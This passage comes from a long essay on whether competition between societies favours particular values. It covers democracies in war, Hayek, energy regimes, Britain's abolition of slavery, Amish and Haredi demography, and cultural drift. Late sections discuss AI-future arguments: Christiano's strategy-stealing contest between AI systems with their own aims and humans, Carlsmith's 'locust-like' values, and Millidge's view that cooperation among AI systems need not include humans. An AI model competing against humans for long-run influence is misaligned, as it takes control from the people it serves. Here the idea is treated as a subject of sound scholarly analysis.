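| Type of government | Won when it started the war | Won when another state attacked it |
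|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 93% | 63% |
| Mixed | 58% | 40% |
| Dictatorship | 60% | 34% |

Reiter and Stam gave two main explanations for democracies' success in war. Elected leaders expect voters to punish a defeat, so they start only wars they are likely to win. Soldiers from democracies, they argued, also show more initiative and have better leaders. Only the second explanation implies that a society's values make it stronger in a fight. Choosing wars carefully doesn't help a country when a neighbour attacks it.

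Michael Desch replied in 2002 that the type of government hardly matters to who wins wars. He argued that many of the wars were not fair tests, because one side was already far stronger or because democracies and dictatorships fought on the same side. The Second World War counts as a victory for Britain and the United States, although the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against the German army.

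In 2009 Alexander Downes reanalysed the data, including draws and separating the countries that joined a war later from those that started it or were its first targets. With these changes, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. Downes also questioned whether elected leaders choose their wars so carefully. President Lyndon Johnson sent American troops into Vietnam in 1965 despite serious doubts about winning, partly because he feared that losing South Vietnam would wreck his domestic programme.

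Reiter and Stam defended their method. The dispute depends on a small number of cases, because democracies started only about fifteen of the wars counted. Democracy may help somewhat in war, but an advantage that depends on how one classifies late joiners is unlikely to decide whether a country survives, especially compared with differences in population and industry.

A military victory can spread democracy, whatever its cause. After 1945 the United States, Britain and France oversaw the founding of a democracy in the parts of Germany they occupied, and the Soviet Union set up a communist dictatorship in its part. Each system lasted as long as the winner's army supported it. In 1989 East Germans protested in large numbers, Soviet troops did not intervene, and within a year East Germany had joined West Germany without a war.

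## Do the values of the society that grows faster win?

A society can gain on its rivals without fighting them if it grows richer or has more children. Many of the East Germans who protested in 1989, for example, wanted to live as well as the West Germans they saw on West German television. People who defend thrift, honest dealing or large families often base their case on this kind of growth.

### Hayek's traditions

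The economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) gave the best-known version of the argument about wealth. In his last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he argued that groups had often kept rules such as private property, honesty, contract, trade and privacy for religious reasons, without understanding what good they did. He thought that groups that followed these rules could divide work among more people, so they grew richer, raised more children and came to outnumber other groups. Hayek concluded that reformers who throw out a tradition because nobody can justify it may destroy something they need to feed themselves.

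Zywicki (2000), in *Was Hayek Right About Group Selection After All?*, notes that Hayek never made clear whether winning groups spread by conquest, migration or imitation. Hayek thought this hardly mattered, since a richer and larger society has the advantage in all three. But the mechanism affects what happens to the value, because imitators may copy a society's property law without its honesty.

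The economist Viktor Vanberg objected in 1986 that this was the kind of group selection that biologists had discredited, since free riders would undermine Hayek's rules from within. Zywicki, a law professor, answers that companies have the same problem, because each employee gains by leaving the work to colleagues, but survive because supervisors catch shirkers. He thinks a rule can spread through competition between groups if it benefits the group enough, can reach new people, and comes with a way to control free riders without much effort, such as leaving punishment to a church or a court.

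Zywicki is right that Vanberg's objection isn't decisive, and some of Hayek's rules hardly need punishment to survive, since a trader known for keeping contracts usually profits from it. But punishment can preserve almost any rule, so Zywicki's defence does not show that the rules Hayek admired will win. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson argued in 1991 that if whole economic systems compete, a mixture of markets and state institutions might win. Zywicki replied that welfare states reward free riders, and wrote of their "imminent bankruptcy". A quarter of a century later, rich democracies still spend about a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and benefits, and by Hayek's own test of survival, the evidence so far favours Hodgson.

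Others doubt Hayek's rules for different reasons. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* argues that market morality is too weak to hold a group together, and that Hayek underrated tribal loyalty. In *More Fatal Conceits*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson notes that Hayek distrusted deliberate planning by governments but seemed content with it inside large firms.

Hayek's prediction that richer groups would have more descendants now looks like the weakest part of his theory. In most rich countries today, women have fewer than two children on average, while women in many poor countries have four or more. A rule that makes a society rich may therefore shrink the share of the world's children who grow up with it, unless other societies adopt it.

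### Values and sources of energy

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the archaeologist Ian Morris argues that each way of obtaining energy favours different values. On a dig in Greece in 1982, he met an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. When someone asked why she wasn't riding, the man said that she didn't have a donkey. Morris argues that such values made sense in a farming society.

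Morris estimates that foragers used around 5,000 kilocalories of food and fuel per person per day. Farmers used up to about 30,000, and Americans now use about 230,000. Foragers move around and own little, so they tend to insist on equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farming societies need people to do heavy, repetitive work on land that somebody else often owns. Farming societies that accepted kings, landlords and the rule of husbands over wives organised this work better and displaced those that did not. Industrial societies need educated workers who can change jobs, and customers who can afford what the factories make. They therefore tend to favour democracy and equality between the sexes, accept some inequality of wealth, and tolerate little violence.

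The book includes replies from critics. The classicist Richard Seaford pointed to ancient Athens, where farmers and craftsmen governed themselves as equals, although they excluded women and kept slaves. He suspected Morris of reading the values of modern capitalism into the past. Morris treats trading cities like Athens as exceptions to the usual farming pattern. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected that values can function only if people believe them to be right, and that nobody can hold a value merely because it suits the energy supply. She seems correct, but her point concerns whether a value is justified, and Morris could still be right about which values spread. Oil-rich monarchies are a harder case for him because they use a great deal of energy and remain very unequal. He could answer that they live by selling fuel and do not depend on an educated workforce, but that answer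 would make his theory harder to test.

If Morris is even roughly right, a society that outgrows its rivals will probably lose some of the values it began with, because growth changes how its people live. Britain began to industrialise under landowners who mostly thought that neither labourers nor women should vote. It became the richest large country in the world, and by 1928 every adult over 21 could vote. Step 5 of the claim, that the value travels with the winner, failed here because growth itself changed the country's values.

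### What a growth lead is worth

Suppose two societies have equally large economies. One keeps some value, say thrift, and grows at 3% a year because of it, while the other drops it and grows at 2%. After *t* years, the first society's economy is (1.03/1.02)ᵗ times as large as the second's.

| How long the lead lasts | Keepers' economy compared with droppers' |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.2 times as large |
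| 50 years | 1.6 times |
| 100 years | 2.7 times |
| 200 years | 7.0 times |

A society that grows faster for a century gains a decisive lead in many kinds of rivalry, but twenty years of faster growth is not enough. If the droppers learn the keepers' methods after twenty years and both then grow at 3%, the keepers stay 22% ahead, which is a smaller gap than already exists between many neighbouring countries. Latecomers also often grow faster than the leader, because they can borrow methods that the leader had to invent.

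Starting size also matters. If the society that keeps the value starts with an economy a tenth the size of the other's, it needs 236 years to catch up, even if it grows one percentage point faster every year. The value would have to survive for about nine generations while that society grew steadily richer, and keep helping it throughout.

Losing a fixed share of income is different from growing more slowly. A society that gives up 2% of its income every year to keep a moral principle, and still grows at 2%, stays about one year behind where it would have been.

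### Britain gives up the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a good test, because Britain gave up a profitable practice while its rivals kept it. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar, mostly with slave labour. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and freed the slaves in Britain's colonies from 1833. Between 1811 and 1850, ships still carried an average of about 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic each decade.

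Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimated that this cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income every year for sixty years. The navy, diplomats and courts account for only 0.05%. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up or lost:

| Loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| The slave trade itself, including supplies for traders | 0.55% |
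| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |

These items and the cost of suppression add up to 1.95%, slightly more than Kaufmann and Pape's total, so "nearly 2%" is about as precise as the estimate can be. The estimate may be too high, because some merchants presumably found other uses for their ships and money. About 5,000 British sailors, soldiers and officials also died in the campaign, mostly of disease.

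The warning that societies that drop a value will lose to those that keep it came true in sugar. British West Indian production fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55% to 15% by 1850. But sugar was a small part of the economy. According to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from about 4% in 1800 to 20% in 1860. The United States overtook it only towards the end of the century, after it had abolished slavery too.

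This case is limited as evidence. Britain kept some of its gains from slavery, since its cotton mills still bought most of their raw cotton from the American South, where slaves grew it. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were declining anyway and that abolition suited British capitalism. If he was right, Britain sacrificed much less. Kaufmann and Pape regard his view as discredited, though some historians still defend parts of it. Britain was also already growing fast, so it could absorb a loss that would have ruined a poorer country.

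Britain then used its power to spread the ban. At the peak, over 14% of the Royal Navy's ships were on anti-slavery patrol, and the patrols freed about 150,000 people. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes the patrols as only modestly successful and says the big change came when Brazil banned the trade in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape attribute that ban to British coercion, which included a short war. So abolition spread through the power of the winning society, as step 5 requires, although it had not helped make Britain strong. It prevailed in Britain because middle-class Protestants outside the established Church wanted to reform their own society, and because governments needed their support several times.

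### Groups with large families

The argument about population is simpler than the argument about wealth. In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann (not the co-author of the slave trade study) argued that strict religious groups will gain on secular people because they have far more children and keep most of them in the group. The usual examples are the Amish and the Haredim. The Amish are a Protestant church in North America whose members mostly farm or work in small businesses, drive horse-drawn buggies and restrict telephones. The Haredim are strictly Orthodox Jews, many of whom live in Israel.

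Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* counts 421,200 Amish, up from 318,390 in 2017. Amish women have about six children on average, and 85% or more of those children join the church as adults. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that researchers had found only 154 converts from outside over the past 70 or 80 years.

*State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) counts 1.31 million Haredim in Israel, or 12.9% of the population, with 6.2 children per woman. About 13.5% of young Haredim leave the community. If nothing changes, Regev and Miletzky expect 5.1 million Haredim by 2065, or 23% of the population. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) gives a higher current count of 1.45 million, and the government's statistical office has forecast a share of 32% by 2065. The figures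 differ partly because researchers have to infer who is Haredi from records such as schooling and address.

If the Amish kept doubling every twenty years, they would number 13.8 billion in three centuries. Nobody expects that, but much slower growth would still be enough to make them a majority somewhere.

### How many have to stay

A simple projection shows the effect of the leaving rate. Suppose a strict church makes up 1% of a country. Its women have six children each, so their children's generation is three times as large as their own. Other women have 1.6 children each, so their children's generation is 0.8 times as large. Nobody joins the church, and those who leave have small families like everyone else outside it.

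| Share of church children who leave | Church's share after 3 generations | After 5 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 88% | 100% |
| 15% | 23% | 64% | 80% |
| 40% | 9% | 26% | 45% |
| 60% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| 70% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

If each generation of church children is *R* times as large as their parents' generation, everyone else's is *S* times as large, and a share *L* of church children leave, the church's long-run share of the population is ((1 − *L*)*R* − *S*) / (*R* − *S*). In this example, *R* is 3 and *S* is 0.8.

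At a leaving rate of 15%, roughly that of the Amish and the Haredim, the church becomes a majority in about 140 years. In the long run, one person in five still lives outside it, and almost all of them descend from church members. At 40%, the church never reaches half the population. If more than two thirds leave, the church's membership shrinks, even though its women still have six children each.

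Leaving matters less over shorter periods. Regev and Miletzky estimate that the Haredi population grows by 3.85% a year before counting people who leave or join, and by 3.45% after. Starting from 1.31 million people, those rates would give 5.9 million and 5.1 million after forty years. If net losses doubled, the population would still reach 4.4 million, more than three times its current size.

### Can high fertility last?

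Economists including Dean Spears and Michael Geruso reject the general claim that high-fertility groups must eventually make the population grow. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that if nobody joins such a group, it shrinks when its children per parent, multiplied by the share who keep its habits, is below one. They also give an example in which people do join. Women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each, and other women have 0.33. Four in five daughters of the first group stay in it, and a quarter of the other women's daughters join it. The whole population still ends up shrinking by just over 1% per generation.

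They add that high fertility is falling nearly everywhere. It fell in 46 of the 48 mostly poorer countries they examined, and in all 16 groups of Indian women they defined by region, religion, education and residence. Religious Americans still have more children than other Americans, but family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the result follows from the mathematics alone, but it is weaker for the Amish and the Haredim. The Amish have about 3.05 children per parent and about 85% of them stay, so each generation is about 2.6 times the size of the last. Either fertility or the share who stay would have to fall a long way for the group to stop growing.

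Cahaner and Malach estimate that Haredi fertility fell from 7.5 children per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023. Amish fertility has hardly changed, although Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, found modest signs of birth control outside the strictest groups. But the same process can work inside these communities. If the less strict parts of a group adopt smaller families, the stricter parts will make up more of it. Among Haredim, Hasidim average 7 children per woman and Sephardim 5.3.

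The share of people who leave also changes over time. A researcher quoted in The Times of Israel's *Not an issue of faith, but rather of lifestyle* says that about 13% of people born between 1957 and 1961 left, and a higher share of earlier generations. She says fewer people left because the community closed itself off more from the 1970s. The Israel Democracy Institute, which counted about 3,000 leavers a year, says the rate has risen more recently among the young.

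A minority can also live in ways that a majority could not. The Amish refuse military service while other Americans defend the country. In Israel, few Haredi men serve in the army, and Cahaner and Malach report that 54% of Haredi men have jobs, compared with 87% of other Jewish men. Haredim volunteer and give to charity more than other Jewish Israelis, largely within their own community. If they became a majority, they would have to supply most of the soldiers and taxes or find a way to do without them. Their habits are already changing. The share of Haredim who use the internet rose from 28% in 2008 to 69% in 2024, and 81% of Haredi women now work.

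### Inheriting a taste for children

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, make a broader argument that needs no strict church. Studies of twins suggest that genes account for 20% to 40% of the differences in family size in modern countries. Collins and Page assume 30%, and their model works like this:

1. Women in a country have 1.6 children on average.
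2. The average child comes from a larger family than that, because large families supply more of the children and childless women supply none. Under the model's assumption about the spread of family sizes, the difference is exactly one, so the average child's family has 2.6 children.
3. Children inherit 30% of that difference, so the next generation has 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9 children per woman.

On this basis they projected 12.4 billion people in the world in 2100, compared with 11.3 billion in the standard United Nations model, and 800 million people in Europe instead of 660 million.

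So far, fertility has gone the other way, falling in the European Union from about 1.5 children per woman in 2018 to under 1.4 in 2023. This doesn't refute the model, because Collins and Page assumed that no new way of life would push fertility down, and said that one might. One of them later agreed, in a comment on Overcoming Bias, that it was fair to ask whether fertility would rebound above replacement. But the decline suggests that learned habits can change family size faster than inherited tastes can restore it. Even if the model proves right, a person can inherit a liking for children from parents who had many without inheriting their religion or customs.

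### The Shakers

The Shakers, a Christian sect that began in England and moved to America in 1774, lived in celibate communities of men and women and shared their property. They had several thousand members around 1840. They grew by winning converts and by taking in orphans, most of whom left as adults. To keep a steady membership of 4,000, a celibate community whose members stay for forty years on average needs 100 recruits a year. When recruits became scarce, the Shaker communities closed one after another. By the 2020s, only two or three Shakers remained, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine.

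The Shakers' values failed under the rule in the projection above, because the Shakers had no children and depended almost entirely on recruits. Unlike Catholic monks, they had no larger church of families to recruit from. Furniture makers still copy their plain, well-made chairs, but the chairs' popularity has done little to spread Shaker values such as celibacy.

### Is selection between cultures now too weak?

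Hanson thinks falling birth rates are one symptom of a wider failure he calls cultural drift. In *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver corrects its course quickly enough. Three hundred years ago, he argues, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed slowly. War, famine and disease destroyed those that went wrong, and their neighbours replaced them. Since then, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into something close to a single elite culture. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now hardly ever die, while activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

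The argument covers only norms that individuals find hard to change alone. Firms still try out new technologies and business methods, and bad ones fail quickly. But if everyone admires long education and late marriage, a couple who marry at 20 lose status, and people can't judge whether the norm does harm by comparing their society with a rival that has different norms. Hanson suspects drift most in fertility, but also in mental illness, regulation, and spending on medicine and education. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, traces the idea to his view that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them.

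Hanson's view has also changed how he sees his own society. In a passage quoted in Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he writes, "I do in fact see my culture as broken". His work offers little reassurance to people who trust present norms because they have survived a long contest, since he thinks that contest largely stopped more than a century ago.

Traits spread slowly among New Guinea's warring clans, which counts against Hanson's view that in the past neighbours quickly replaced a failing culture. He could reply that famine and plague caused much of the selection among peasants, while the New Guinea estimates mostly concern war. But if selection between cultures was always slow, it shaped older norms less than he supposes, and its weakness today is less of a change.

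Hanson's claim of a single world culture is also exaggerated, since people in different countries still give clearly different answers in surveys. Hayek expected faster communication to speed up competition between cultures, because people could see and adopt what worked elsewhere. Hayek and Hanson may both be right, since copying spreads a successful norm quickly but leaves fewer different norms to compare.

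A reader of Overcoming Bias objected to Hanson's use of the word "drift", which in biology means random change, because birth rates are falling almost everywhere. Hanson allows for some predictable change, such as a return to the easygoing habits of foragers. The reader preferred to see the decline as multilevel selection, in which individuals gain from something that harms their society. That view suggests remedies such as rules or rewards that make the useful behaviour benefit the individual, which are milder than harsher competition between societies. Hanson lists more war, poverty and disease as possible remedies, and acknowledges that they would do severe harm. Another reader pointed out that any method of locking in good values would work just as well for people who want to lock in low fertility.

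"Maladaptive" here means only that a way of life leaves fewer successors, which does not make it bad. Hanson answers that anyone who hopes to achieve something through distant descendants needs to have descendants. That is true, but people also pass on values to people who aren't their descendants, as the Greeks did.

Hanson expects groups like the Amish and the Haredim to dominate the world within a few centuries, as Christians took over the Roman Empire by doubling about every twenty years. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated a similar growth rate for the early Christians, about 40% per decade. But much of their growth came from converts, and the Amish have almost none. Hanson also doesn't think this dominance would last. He predicts that once these groups ruled a rich and peaceful world, they would produce cultural activists of their own and begin to drift too.

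## Can rivals with different values compete equally well?

Hanson expects strict religious groups to dominate because they have large families. But their secular neighbours could also have six children each without adopting the religion. If a society can copy whatever makes its rivals strong and keep its own aims, competition would not favour one set of aims over another. Step 3 of the claim, that the value yields power, would then fail for every value.

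People who write about advanced AI and the far future have worked out this argument in the most detail. They ask whether humans could compete with machines or later civilisations with different values, but the reasoning applies equally well to two villages.

### Same methods, different aims

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a contest between AI systems with aims of their own and a group of people with similar resources. He assumed that for any method the AI systems could use to gain influence over the long-run future, the people have an equivalent method that would gain them about as much. This influence is flexible, meaning its owner can later use it for any purpose, as with money or land. Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments, not as an established fact.

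The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could also win by making any opening move and then following that strategy, since an extra mark never hurts.

Suppose one society wants to build temples and its rival wants to hold song festivals. Both first save for a century, train the same number of spearmen, and make the same alliances. Their wealth grows by 3% a year, so each ends up with about 19 times what it started with, which it then spends on its own aim. Neither aim gave its society a competitive advantage. Meiji Japan came close to this when it bought Western weapons while teaching its children Japanese loyalties.

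The example works because temples and festivals are things to spend winnings on, but the duty to turn out against raiders is also a way to win. A society that drops the duty can still copy its rivals' muster and fines. But if men fight well only when they care about their neighbours, it cannot fight as well as its rivals without taking back the value. So strategy stealing protects societies that drop a value only when they can copy the practice without the belief behind it.

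Even when methods are separable, a society may not copy them well. The researcher Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that people may fail to understand a rival's more complex or subtle strategies. They may also care less about the long run than their rivals do. Christiano thought caring less would set them back only once. If 30% of the south bank's wealth belongs to people who want to spend it now, the south enters the contest with 70 for every 100 the north has. If both then grow at the same rate, the south's share stays at 41% of the total instead of half. Dai answered that even a single loss could be large, and that people who thought harder about it might wish they had cared more about the future.

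### When a society cannot copy its rival

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith went through the ways strategy stealing could fail. He asked whether good values can survive competition over the very long term, but most of his cases have counterparts among ordinary societies.

Some values forbid particular methods. A society that will not lie, torture or poison wells cannot copy rivals that do, so societies that drop these values gain wherever the forbidden methods work. But keeping such a rule can also help. Neighbours will sign treaties with a society known never to break a promise, and a known liar can gain that advantage only by becoming honest. Carlsmith doubts that we know whether dropping or keeping such values helps more often. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but he thinks this is a small sample of the possible political systems,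 and more ruthless ones might turn out to be stronger.

He worries most about a rival that wants only to grow. He called such value systems locust-like, though by the end of the talk he regretted the word because it makes them sound like pests. Most societies want power in order to do something with it, so they set aside some resources for that purpose, while a locust-like society uses everything it has to get more.

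Suppose two peoples start with one island each in a sea of 100 wooded islands. The first people want to live among trees, so they leave half of them standing, and the settlers of each new island build enough canoes to settle two more in the next generation. Their rivals fell every tree and settle three more from each new island. After three generations, the forest people hold 15 islands and their rivals hold 40. If the two then divide the remaining 45 in proportion to their canoes, the forest people end with 22 and their rivals with 78. The forest people cannot copy their rivals' strategy, because it would destroy the trees they wanted to live among.

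Societies that drop the value gain in this example, but how much they gain depends on how much extra growth they get from the destruction. If felling every tree allowed only 1% more settlements, the final count would be 49 to 51. Carlsmith's own version concerns galaxies, and he says he doesn't know enough about the physics of space travel to judge how large the advantage would be.

A society can become locust-like over time. Carlsmith suggests that people who pursue money or weapons as a means may come to want them for their own sake, and may then compete better because nothing else distracts them. If people on the south bank arm to protect their festivals, their grandchildren may care more about the army than the festivals.

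Caring about something can also make a society easier to hurt. Carlsmith gives the example of a future in which good agents have to protect frail humans from stronger rivals who have no such burden. Suppose the north bank of the river pays any ransom for a captured child, while the south bank has stopped caring and pays nothing. Raiders will soon learn to target the north bank. This gives an advantage to the bank that dropped the value, although spearmen may take more risks for a bank that never abandons its captives.

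Societies also differ in how carefully they pass on their values. Imagine a careful people who found a new village only when they are sure it will keep the duty to defend. Each of their villages founds one more every generation, so after three generations one village has become eight, and all eight keep the duty. Each village of a careless people founds three more every generation, and each new village has an even chance of keeping the duty if its parent village does. If they also start with one village that keeps the duty, after three generations they have 64 villages, of which about 16 keep it.

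The careless people have produced twice as many dutiful villages as the careful people. But 48 of the 72 villages on the river have dropped the duty, and their share is growing. The two policies produce equal numbers of dutiful villages when the chance of keeping the duty is one in three. If the chance were one in five, the careless people would have only about four. Taking some risk with the duty may therefore be the best way to spread it as widely as possible, but keeping it as the custom of the river requires preventing the careless people from expanding.

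Finally, some ideas persuade more easily than others. Two rivals with equally good preachers can still win different numbers of converts if one preaches comfort and the other asks people to stand guard in the cold. Societies that keep a value gain if outsiders find it attractive, as Schmookler thought people found the idea of liberty. Societies that drop it gain if the value is a burden that people are glad to be talked out of.

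Carlsmith admits that the argument is slightly unfair, because he can pick the most dangerous possible rival. A real society competes only with rivals that exist, and they may have scruples and weaknesses of their own. He also doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A value that is a handicap against one neighbour may be an advantage against another. Courage, for example, was more useful against clubs than against muskets.

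### Races that leave everyone worse off

Competition can also destroy something that all the competitors value. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote about this in a widely read essay, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He named this kind of competition after Moloch, a god in the Bible to whom people sacrificed their children. Each side gives something up to get ahead, its rivals do the same, and nobody ends up ahead.

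One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. With all 1,000 polluting, nobody earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699 each.

Every other owner has the same reason to switch off his filter, since doing so always gains him $299. Owners who keep their filters always earn less than those who don't, but once more than 300 farms have switched off, even the polluters earn less than the $700 that everyone had at the start.

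Carlsmith thinks the essay does not distinguish this kind of race clearly enough from the failures of strategy stealing. All 1,000 owners prefer $700 to nothing, so they would all gain from an agreement that forces everyone to run a filter. The forest people cannot offer their rivals a similar agreement, because the locust-like people do not see felling the trees as a loss. Holding back in the hope that others will do the same makes sense on the lake, but on the islands it only gives the rivals more land.

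*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that niceness can win if people are about 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. In the lake example, that much goodwill would not stop an owner from switching off his filter. Switching it off gains him $299 and costs the other 999 owners $999 in total, which he would count as only about $50 if he weighs their losses at 5% of his own. But goodwill could help fund enforcement. Suppose an inspector who would keep every filter running costs $1,000 a month. A wholly selfish owner would not pay for this alone, because he would gain only $700. An owner who cares 5% as much about the others as about himself would value their gain at nearly $35,000, so he would gladly pay the full $1,000. A little concern for others may therefore be more useful for supporting enforcement than for replacing it.

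Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, had described a more extreme version of the problem in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined software minds that could copy themselves. Minds that spent all their time on work and copying would outnumber those that kept some time for music, jokes, games and love. If conscious experience did not help with the work, it might disappear too. He argued that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

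Whether an agreement would be enough depends on what the hard-working minds want. If they miss the music and gave it up only to keep pace, they are in the same position as the fish farmers and would welcome a shared day off. If they have stopped wanting it, those who still want it would have to restrain them by force or outnumber them.

### Does competition favour cooperation?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued the opposite case in a talk in December 2025. Humans evolved under fierce competition and ended up with friendship, kindness and a sense of justice. Millidge thinks competition produced these values because groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. Anger helps punish cheats, and even envy is useful, because it keeps any one member from becoming powerful enough to ignore the rest. He expects many competing AI systems to develop similar values for the same reasons.

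He also doubts that competition ends with one type of competitor everywhere. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that looks much the same from place to place, yet there are a great many species. When one species does very well, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. People similarly form coalitions against whoever is getting too strong. Empires also stop growing because a ruler cannot be everywhere and has to send out generals and tax collectors who have their own interests.

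Millidge says that for cooperative values to evolve, the parties need roughly equal power, something to gain from one another, a memory of past dealings, and a way to communicate. They also have to be unable to calculate exactly when cheating will benefit them. In his view, rules such as "do not steal" are shortcuts for people who cannot work out each case, and a mind that could work it out would not need the rule.

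Whether honesty pays can depend on power. Suppose two villages exchange goods each autumn. If both are honest, each gains 3. A village that cheats an honest partner gains 5 and the partner gets nothing, while two cheats gain 1 each. If a cheated village never deals honestly with that partner again, honesty pays as long as there is at least an even chance of another exchange. But this works only if the cheated village can refuse. If the stronger village can take the goods and gain 5 every year, it has no reason to be honest.

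A commenter on the talk objected that competition had produced goodness mainly among humans of similar power, and that other animals have not fared well from human success. Millidge largely agreed, replying that competition can produce goodness but does not always do so, and that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans.

Groups of similar power may still fight, as the Turkana and their neighbours do in cattle raids. Competition there seems to have favoured cooperation within each people and hostility towards outsiders, as in Darwin's example of the two tribes.

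Other commenters objected that cooperating out of self-interest is different from caring about someone. A partner who is friendly for the sake of trade will stop when the trade is no longer profitable, but a friend may not. One commenter compared this to companies, which have reputations and keep agreements although nobody values a company's existence for its own sake. The objection matters for step 5 because, if competition preserves only the useful behaviour, the muster may survive on the river among people who feel nothing for their neighbours.

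Human history suggests that cooperation and caring are hard to separate, because people who cooperate for long enough often come to care about each other. This probably happens because of how human minds work, so Millidge's argument looks more persuasive for human societies than for the AI systems he had in mind.

### What could bring the selection to an end

With strategy stealing, competition would continue but would not favor some values over others. Competition could also stop. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming, which fed more people from the same land. Farmers therefore displaced hunter-gatherers over thousands of years, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they replaced.

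Assadi names three conditions, any of which could prevent such a future.

1. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people do not want.
2. Independent societies could make strong agreements to do the same.
3. Defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its rivals.

No government has ever ruled the whole world, but one could if countries gradually handed over power or if one country conquered the rest. Britain's share of the world economy rose from about 1% to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and Assadi suggests that a similar jump might take a country with 15% today to 95%.

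Agreements do not need a ruler, as the fishermen of Alanya showed, and governments also reached one without a ruler when they restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But agreements over power are harder to keep. Suppose two countries both believe that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed land 60 to 40 and avoid fighting. But the larger share would make the first country stronger and able to demand more, so the second may prefer to fight now. One proposed remedy is for each side to deposit a large sum beforehand, which it loses if it breaks the terms. Assadi also discusses machines that rivals could build together to enforce a treaty, though each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them.

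Assadi suggests the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering, as an example of safe defence. Before ships could reach them, distance protected them as well as an army could, as it did the Moriori. Strong defences would also help a society that wanted to steal its rivals' strategies. It could compete as ruthlessly as they did until it was safe, and only then turn to what it valued. But its people would have to keep wanting the same things throughout. If the south bank gives up its festivals for a century to pay for walls, its people may no longer know the songs or want the festivals back.

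Assadi turns the three conditions into a minimum estimate of how likely an evolutionary future is:

chance of an evolutionary future ≥ chance of no world government × chance of no strong agreements, given no world government × chance of no strong defence, given neither of the others

Someone who thinks each of these chances is 50% should put the result at 12.5% or more. To get it below 1%, they would have to be nearly 80% confident at every step that the condition would be met. The calculation assumes that competition will shape the future if all three conditions fail, and that humanity doesn't die out first.

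Selection between societies is currently weak, which worries Hanson, but that may not last. Assadi points out that technology now changes too fast for selection to spread the institutions best suited to any one stage. If progress slows down, the same practices could remain advantageous for thousands of years, long enough for even slow selection to spread them. Growth in wealth per person may also stop eventually, which would leave societies with less to spare for values that don't help them compete.

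Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some limits on competition, at least to keep locust-like values from growing too strong. But a government that can stop any dangerous value from spreading can also stop any other value, and it may be incompetent or cruel. He compares such a government to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy said that one of them would overthrow him.

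Peace under a world government would not preserve any particular value, because people would still shirk, copy their friends and laugh at old duties, and officials would still compete for promotion. The government also might not last. Assadi notes that even a million years of rule would cover only a tiny part of the time left before the earth becomes uninhabitable. If the government broke up, its successors would compete with one another, each with whatever values its people then held.
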